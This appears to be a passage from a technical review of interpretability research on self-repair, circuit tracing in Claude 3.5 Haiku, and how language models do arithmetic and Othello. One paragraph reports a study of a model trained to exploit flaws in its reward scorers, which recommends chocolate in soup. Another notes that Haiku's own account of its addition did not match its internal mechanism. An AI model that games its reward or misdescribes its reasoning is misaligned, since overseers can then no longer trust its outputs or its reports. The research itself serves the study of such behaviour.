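The opposing components may serve a purpose other than repair. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to limit overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy too much. Repair would then be a by-product, because a head that corrects excessive copying does less when there is less copying.

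Gupta and colleagues' results fit this. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues also followed four of the models through training and found that suppression broadly grew and shrank with this middle-layer excess. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the other heads' response also weakens in larger models.

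A broader explanation is iterative inference, the idea that each layer updates an estimate of the answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. Several heads might then be able to do the same task. The earliest would do it and add a signal to the stream marking it as done. If that head were removed, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the task instead. Self-repair would then require no special mechanism.

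Some direct evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2 small's backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to copy names. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* that the prediction error falls as the stream passes through the layers. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy from running some layers of a trained model more than once.

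The last two results are weaker evidence than the first. A strict sequence of different steps could also bring the stream closer to the answer at each layer, and extra passes might help for other reasons. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, which is circular if iterative inference is also supposed to explain self-repair.

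Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against iterative inference. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from repair, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of specialised steps that later layers can't easily repeat. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that models work in four stages, starting with early layers that join the pieces of a word or name. If so, a late layer is unlikely to redo an early layer's job. Iterative inference may still describe the final steps of a task, such as copying a name, where the best-documented backups occur.

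McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They don't say how this would cause repair. Perhaps overlapping directions interfere with each other and later components learn to subtract the interference. Removing a signal would then also remove the need for the correction. This could account for released opposition, but it doesn't obviously explain why spare heads copy the right name.

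Finally, some repair may only be a side effect of the experiments. An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and training never shaped its response to such states. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but became more cautious when they found that normalisation caused part of it. Extreme values can't be the whole explanation, since Ahmad and colleagues saw graded responses while keeping the core between two values that it takes on real statements. But even in their experiments, the rest of the model was processing a true statement while one or two of its neurons had the values for a false one.

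## Tracing intact computations: several routes to one answer

Removal experiments show how a model behaves after damage, which may differ from how it ordinarily works. Circuit tracing instead follows how the undamaged model produces a particular answer. Anthropic published two companion papers on the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model released in October 2024.

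### How circuit tracing works

Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow a computation from neuron to neuron. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a stand-in for the model out of units that are easier to label. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Train a replacement.** A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of every MLP layer. Its units are called features. The version for Haiku has 30 million of them, but only about 235 are active at any one token. Many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
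2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model, measure what the transcoder gets wrong and add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.
3. **Draw an attribution graph.** The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate answers. Each link shows how much one node adds to another.
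4. **Prune it.** Removing the least influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller and costs about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
5. **Group the nodes.** A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers combine features with similar roles by hand.
6. **Test it.** They change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

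With $x^l$ for the stream that the MLP in layer $l$ reads, the transcoder's features $f^l$ and its estimate $\hat{m}^l$ of the MLP output are

$$f^l = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l\right), \qquad \hat{m}^l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f^k.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and active features.

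Once attention and normalisation are frozen, features affect each other linearly. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct paths between them. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the link contributes 2. The incoming links add up to the feature's whole input, so this extends direct logit attribution from the final answer to the steps before it.

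Before the correction, the replacement is far from an exact match for the original model. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

The tests in the original model also have limits. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a feature to the negative of its normal value, which pushes against its usual effect as well as removing it. They freeze attention patterns and fix the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. Under these conditions the direct links in a graph are almost certain to pass the test, so the informative results are the effects further along. Freezing attention also rules out some self-repair. GPT-2 small's backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers are removed, which they couldn't do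 with frozen attention.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In a single attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both a route that first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and a route that uses a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" separately activates "say a capital" features. Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

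The best evidence for the two-step route comes from replacing the intermediate state. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model therefore uses its representation of the state to reach the capital, and the later steps can work correctly with a different state.

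The graph also has positive links directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. This shortcut is a heuristic because it works only for pairs the model has memorised, while the two-step route should work for any city whose state the model knows. When the swap introduced a strong signal for California, the shortcut alone couldn't keep the answer at "Austin". None of these interventions isolates the shortcut, so they don't show how much it normally contributes.

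The shortcut might also be less direct than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders make links that skip layers much more prominent. A link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could therefore represent several steps in the original model, possibly including one that involves Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one route to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. In the first route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku combines the two results to get 95. The full graph also contains a route of intermediate precision.

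Neither route is enough alone. Suppose "near 92" means 88 to 97, which leaves ten candidates. The last-digit route allows 17, since two-digit numbers ending in 6 and 9 can add up to 35, 45 and so on up to 195. If each route adds 2 to the logit of every candidate it allows, 95 gets 4 and every other number gets 2 or nothing. Removing either route leaves a tie, among ten numbers without the last-digit route or 17 without the size route.

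The size route's estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, because the answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. An estimate of 92 gives the correct answer, 95, because it is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would wrongly give 85.

Ameisen and colleagues' interventions support this division. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91. Both answers were in the nineties, with only the last digit wrong. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers disrupted the size route but did not affect the last-digit route.

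The last-digit route also has an order. Between the digits of the two numbers and the digit of the sum are "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why some such step is necessary. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left, so the left side is positive. At least one pair on the right must then also have a positive input, even though those pairs add up to 4 and 6. A single feature therefore can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers, and the model has to combine several narrower features.

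For this reason Ameisen and colleagues speak of a "graph of heuristics", adapting the phrase "bag of heuristics" from an earlier study of arithmetic. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers. But the heuristics cover the task well, since Haiku correctly answered all the simple addition prompts tested, which included every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A model can therefore be perfectly accurate on a task without following a single textbook procedure. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what they found in the graph.

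### Michael Jordan and basketball

When someone asks Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, two routes favour "basketball". One starts from features for Michael Jordan and leads to basketball in particular. The other starts from the word "sport" and favours the names of sports in general.

Ameisen and colleagues traced a similar prompt in more detail in the 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The Jordan route raised "basketball" and lowered "football", while the sport route raised both. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group of features, so the two routes are at least partly independent.

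Testing an invented name shows what the sport route does on its own. Haiku normally declines to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, because features for being unable to answer outweigh those that favour naming a sport. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the refusal by activating features that normally indicate a known answer. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

### Duplicate routes and divided labour

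These cases involve different kinds of parallel pathway, which matters for what an ablation would do.

| Prompt | Route | What it favours alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Through Texas | Austin |
| | Direct from Dallas | Austin |
| 36 + 59 | Rough size | Numbers near 92 |
| | Last digit | Numbers ending in 5 |
| Michael Jordan's sport | From "Michael Jordan" | Basketball |
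| | From "sport" | Any sport |

Only the Dallas routes are close to duplicates. They reach the same answer by different rules, an example of degeneracy, and either might compensate for the loss of the other. Each addition route supplies information that the other lacks, and losing one changes the answer in a predictable way. The basketball routes are in between. The Jordan route could perhaps produce the answer without the sport route, but not the other way round. On a question about Jordan's birthplace, the Jordan route would need some other input to keep it from producing "basketball".

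Parallel pathways are therefore not necessarily redundant. They also do not rule out a unified algorithm, because a procedure can have two parts that run at the same time. A programmer could write "estimate the sum, find its last digit, then choose the nearest match" as a single procedure, and it would work whenever the estimate was close enough.

A near-duplicate route can matter even if it is weak. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model given extra training to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. One of those flaws rewarded chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features representing the scoring flaws contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate", and several routes that didn't depend on them contributed more. Pushing the weaker features in the negative direction still changed the answer to "vegetables". But a negative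 push does more than remove a route, so this doesn't show that the other routes would have failed to produce "chocolate" if the weak one had only been removed.

### Many routes made from shared parts

Lindsey and colleagues report that the model used several parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. In some medical examples, Haiku seemed to use many heuristics at once to decide what to ask about a patient, and some of them made more clinical sense than others. This is the strongest support from circuit tracing for the many-heuristics reading.

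The same study also found parts that work in very different contexts. The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in several kinds of text that contain no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical observations, one period starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
- In a table of costs that rise by a nearly constant amount, it is active where the model predicts the next cost.
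- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995.

In the citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the rule implies, so the feature does affect the answer.

This feature handles only one pair of final digits, as a heuristic would, but it does so wherever the model has to add. A model could contain many such rules and still have a general method of addition, if its other parts detect when to add and select which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how Haiku does this.

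Translation gives a similar result. Haiku completed the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although this required about four times the features' ordinary strength. Separate features determined which language to answer in, so the routes divide the work but largely share the step that finds the meaning.

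### Adding up facts

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had already found parallel routes with a method that needs no replacement model. They studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls facts, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", where the subject is the Colosseum and the relation is being in a country.

They used direct logit attribution, but they also split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from. They found four mechanisms that favour the right answer:

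- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and favour facts about it. For the Colosseum, these could include both Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and favour many possible answers, such as Italy and Spain, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both, so a single head can carry two routes.
- MLP layers also favour many answers that fit the relation.

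A head counts as a subject head if the subject tokens supply more than ten times as much of its direct effect on the right answer as the relation tokens do, averaged over prompts with the same relation. For relation heads, the ratio is reversed.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the right answer's logit, the components favour clearly different sets of tokens, and their sum favours the right answer even where some of them alone would not. The second condition matters most because differences in which tokens the components favour can be evidence of separate mechanisms, while the sum itself is not.

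The clearest sign of independence is that the subject heads "misfire". On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still favours "basketball". This wouldn't happen if the model first processed the question and then retrieved only the relevant fact. The relation heads don't seem to depend on the subject. Patching the main ones didn't reduce performance on average, although other components could have compensated and hidden a small effect. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

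The routes partly overlap. Earlier research suggests that the first MLP layers look up many facts about a subject and store them at its last token, before the model processes the relation. If so, the subject heads all read from this one store. This is the reverse of the toy bottleneck system, in which many detectors feed one mediator.

Chughtai and colleagues also point out that the choice of measure can hide a route. On the name task, anything that favours all names equally cancels out of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between the names, but not why it gives a name at all. Measuring "basketball" against "football" would similarly hide most of the sport route.

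### When a graph shows too many routes, or too few

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Their description of parallel routes as "the rule, not the exception" therefore applies to the prompts they investigated, and we can't use it to estimate how often models in general use such routes.

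Graphs can also show more routes than the model has, because large transcoders tend to split one concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Haiku might have different mechanisms for saying "during" in different contexts, or the transcoder might have split one mechanism into several features. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Splitting also makes shared mechanisms harder to detect, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalisation they found as a lower bound.

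Other properties of the method can hide redundancy. A single cross-layer feature can represent computation that the original model repeats over many layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. If the repeated layers could partly replace one another, the simpler graph would not show it.

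Graphs built with frozen attention also miss routes that work by changing where the model attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. The same problem would arise in GPT-2 small's name task, where the position and token signals both work by steering the name movers' attention. A graph would probably link the recipient's name to the output but miss the two signals that selected it.

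By default, a graph also includes only active features, so it omits any backup that stays inactive until something fails. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Conditional co-ablation does something similar for attention heads.

The two addition routes are probably real, because suppressing one group of features changes the last digit of a sum but leaves its approximate size alone, and splitting one mechanism into several features can't explain that. The evidence for the direct link from Dallas to Austin is weaker. It rests mostly on the graph, and feature splitting or skipped steps could affect it.

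Tests of whole graphs gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, their responses one layer later were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so there is less reason to trust long chains in a graph than short ones.

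### Open models and a dispute about units

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for models whose weights anyone can download. Its first uses included studying multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, both much smaller than today's leading models.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalls facts through several interpretable paths. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This agrees with the earlier tracing results, but the evidence comes from neurons rather than transcoder features. It does not show whether the neurons apply different rules or each carry out part of the same rule.

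Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that they can therefore study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable units that a short description can capture. If they are right, researchers could check the Dallas shortcut and similar links in the original network, where no transcoder could have split a mechanism or skipped a step.

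Even with better units, explanations might still be long. The most consistent finding in Lindsey and colleagues' case studies was that the mechanisms were complex, even on simple prompts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into parts. The team now prioritises work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misaligned behaviour and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what happens inside them. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

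## Arithmetic and board games taken apart: many rules or one procedure

For a few tasks, researchers have tried to recover the whole procedure a model uses, not just the routes behind single answers. Two groups studied addition in largely the same language models and reached conflicting results. One found thousands of neurons that apply separate rules, and the other found a single geometric method. Small networks trained only on addition help explain the conflict, because researchers understand their weights almost completely.

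### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number up to about 1,000 and so produces these answers in one step.

They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. For each of the four operations, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) are enough to preserve most of the model's performance. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation, and the four sets only partly overlap.

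Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had a pattern that a person could name, and they grouped these patterns into five types:

- **Range:** one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
- **Remainder:** another neuron is active when the result is divisible by 8.
- **Digit pattern:** another is active when the middle digit of the result is 6.
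- **Identical numbers:** some neurons are active when both numbers are the same, and for subtraction they favour "0".
- **Several results:** in division, some neurons favour a set of two to four unrelated answers.

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of plausible answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers.

An automated procedure sorted the neurons by comparing each one with each candidate rule. Suppose 500 prompts fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The procedure takes the 500 prompts on which the neuron is most active and assigns the neuron to the rule if at least 60% of them fit it. For neurons that write directly to the answer, it first multiplies the activation by how strongly the neuron's output favours the right number. The procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. The labels are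 approximate, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside its rule, and the researchers chose the rule types after looking at the neurons.

Removal experiments support the labels. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all its neurons and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others fell less. The model still got most of the fitting prompts right, partly because several other rules also apply to each of them. Removing neurons from many rules that all fit one prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the fitting rules brought accuracy close to zero.

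This resembles the toy vote system, with many small votes for the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

The account explains mistakes less well. On average, the prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the prompts it got right. They should have had fewer if the model failed because it lacked a suitable rule. The matching neurons did contribute slightly less to the right answer on the prompts the model got wrong, but we would expect that of almost any mechanism when the answer is wrong.

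### Rules on both sides of a board

Nikankin and colleagues compare their result with one from the board game Othello, in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Researchers had trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of random legal moves until it could predict which moves were legal next. The model was never shown a board, but by 2023 researchers could read the state of every square from its activations. A simple linear readout worked almost perfectly once they labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by color. Editing the activations to represent a different board also changed the predicted moves to suit that board.

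In 2024, researchers found many local rules in both steps of what looks like a unified algorithm, which works out the board and then finds the legal moves.

In the first step, one neuron is active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This rule does not apply one row down, whereas a general rule for flipping discs would. It also ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes makes a mistake that later layers have to correct.

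In the second step, the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect disc arrangements that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 relevant arrangements, and neurons in just three layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. Removing these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%. In the last layer, removing similar neurons raised it by 15%, so they had been suppressing legal moves. This may be because the moves in the training games were random, which rewards a model for spreading its probability evenly over all the legal ones.

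The Othello model therefore has many heuristics on either side of a shared internal board, much like the toy bottleneck system. Calling the whole model a bag of heuristics or a single algorithm would be misleading.

The network's design may also rule out the obvious algorithm, which is to update the board one move at a time. To compute which discs a move flips, the model needs the board from before that move. It finishes computing that board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next position can't read from those. Rules that are usually right, with corrections afterwards, might be the best this kind of network can do. Its 25 million parameters are also more than enough to store them. The researchers could not exclude a compact algorithm running alongside the rules, but they thought it unlikely.

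### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that addition also has a shared intermediate representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted might read from this representation or write to it.

They model the residual stream at a number $a$ as

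$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}, \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a matrix that they fit to the model. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each sine and cosine pair puts the number on a circle, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with $T = 10$, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one point, so this circle records the last digit. The circle with $T = 2$ separates odd from even numbers, and the one with $T = 100$ gives the approximate size.

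Adding a number then becomes a rotation by its angle. On the circle with $T = 10$, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

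To measure how much the helix captures, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number, then inserted a vector for the original number and recorded how far the right answer's logit rose. They compared the real vector with the fitted helix, which has nine dimensions, and with the nine directions in which the real vectors vary most. These are the results at the best layer for each method:

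| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the real vector's effect. It does worse than the nine main directions on the last two tasks, so the model must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The fit is also good for single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts, and replacing their inputs with fitted waves keeps roughly three quarters of that performance.

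GPT-J's mistakes also support the helix. When its answer is wrong, it is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The helix could explain both errors, because any component with a period of 10 favours every number with the right last digit. If the right answer is 67, the strongest rivals are therefore 57 and 77. Forgetting to carry the 1 is a less likely explanation. It would also make an answer 10 too low, but then these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they were not.

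Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for the sum. They suspect the model uses the standard trigonometric identities, but a collection of heuristics could in principle produce the same output. The helix for the sum also explains less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the clock could be one method among several, particularly in Llama.

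The range of numbers matters as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J on numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues measured only 23% on numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark prompted the model to output only a number, which explains part of the gap. But GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, with a sharp break at 100. Its clock may therefore be a single procedure that covers only a limited range, much as a heuristic does.

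### One formula and several frequencies

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first found the clock algorithm in a network small enough to study weight by weight. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, which it could not have done by memorising sums.

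The network places each number on several circles, and the numbers go around each circle at a different rate, or frequency. For frequency $k$, a candidate answer $c$ gets a score proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits.

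The same formula modulo 7 is small enough to work out by hand. There are only three distinct frequencies, so with equal weights the score of candidate $c$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{7}\right).$$

The score depends only on how far $c$ is from the right answer, counting around the circle in either direction:

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
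| $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| $k = 3$ | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With all three frequencies, the right answer leads every other answer by 3.5. If we drop $k = 3$, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.40, a lead of 1.6. Dropping $k = 1$ or $k = 2$ instead gives the same two scores. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. The right answer still scores highest, but errors that lowered its score by 0.2 and raised the other by 0.2 would change the result.

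So the model still works after losing any one frequency, or even two, but the remaining frequencies don't change their output to compensate. This is again a vote with some margin. Unlike the neurons in the bag of heuristics, all three waves follow one formula and differ only in $k$.

The copies are useful because each frequency gives its next-highest score to different wrong answers, so the wrong answers' scores mostly cancel out. Three copies of $k = 1$ would give the right answer a score of 3 and its neighbours 1.87, a lead of only 1.13.

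Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real network. Removing any one of its five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. The network therefore relies on one method, and the little else it computes slightly worsens its predictions.

For part of its training, the model had a second method. It first memorised the training pairs, then built up the circles over several thousand passes through the data while it could still recall some of the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, eventually removed those answers. A redundant route can therefore disappear if training penalises the weights it needs. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in Pythia-6.9B and found none. The heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance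 at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and many of the final ones appeared gradually after that.

*Assign and Add* (2026) finds the same kind of waves in a small model that adds plain numbers and numbers stored in variables. The inputs to the model's neurons match the predicted formula almost perfectly.

### Clocks, pizzas and what counts as the same algorithm

Even such a simple task has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that small changes in design led to different algorithms. The clock has to multiply sines and cosines together, which a transformer can do with its attention weights. In a network with fixed attention weights, Zhong and colleagues found a method that instead takes the average of the two numbers' positions. The average lies inside the circle, and the network works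 out which slice of the circle it falls in, hence the name "pizza". The two methods score a candidate as follows, with $w = 2\pi k/59$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although the sums are different. The network can't tell such pairs apart using one circle, and pairs that are nearly opposite are also difficult.

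Using more circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For 5 + 2 in the modulo 7 example, the extra factor is 0.22 for $k = 1$, 0.90 for $k = 2$ and 0.62 for $k = 3$. With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer would score 0.22 and the best wrong one 0.14, but with all three circles the scores are 1.75 and 0.22.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. Their pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network with three circles got every pair right. Zhong and colleagues describe the extra circles as error correction. A pizza network can't do the task properly without them, whereas in a clock network they mainly add margin.

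Clocks and pizzas are a good example of degeneracy, since they give the same answers on most pairs but are weak on different ones. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they are nevertheless two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

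The networks do something similar, but their lists of candidates are approximate. Each neuron is active for a band of neighbouring positions on its circle, which narrows the answer to certain candidates. Neurons with other frequencies allow different candidates, and the right answer is the one they all support. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. They could replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

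They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds up $m$ waves with equal weights and random frequencies, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads all others by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

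Trained networks tend not to combine frequencies that would lead to the same mistakes. In arithmetic modulo 91, a network that has learned frequency 7 is less likely to learn 14. McCracken and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the wrong answers that the two frequencies would favour. In deeper networks, some later neurons repeat the first layer's calculation. These networks use fewer frequencies but have larger margins, and McCracken and colleagues suggest that the repetition corrects errors.

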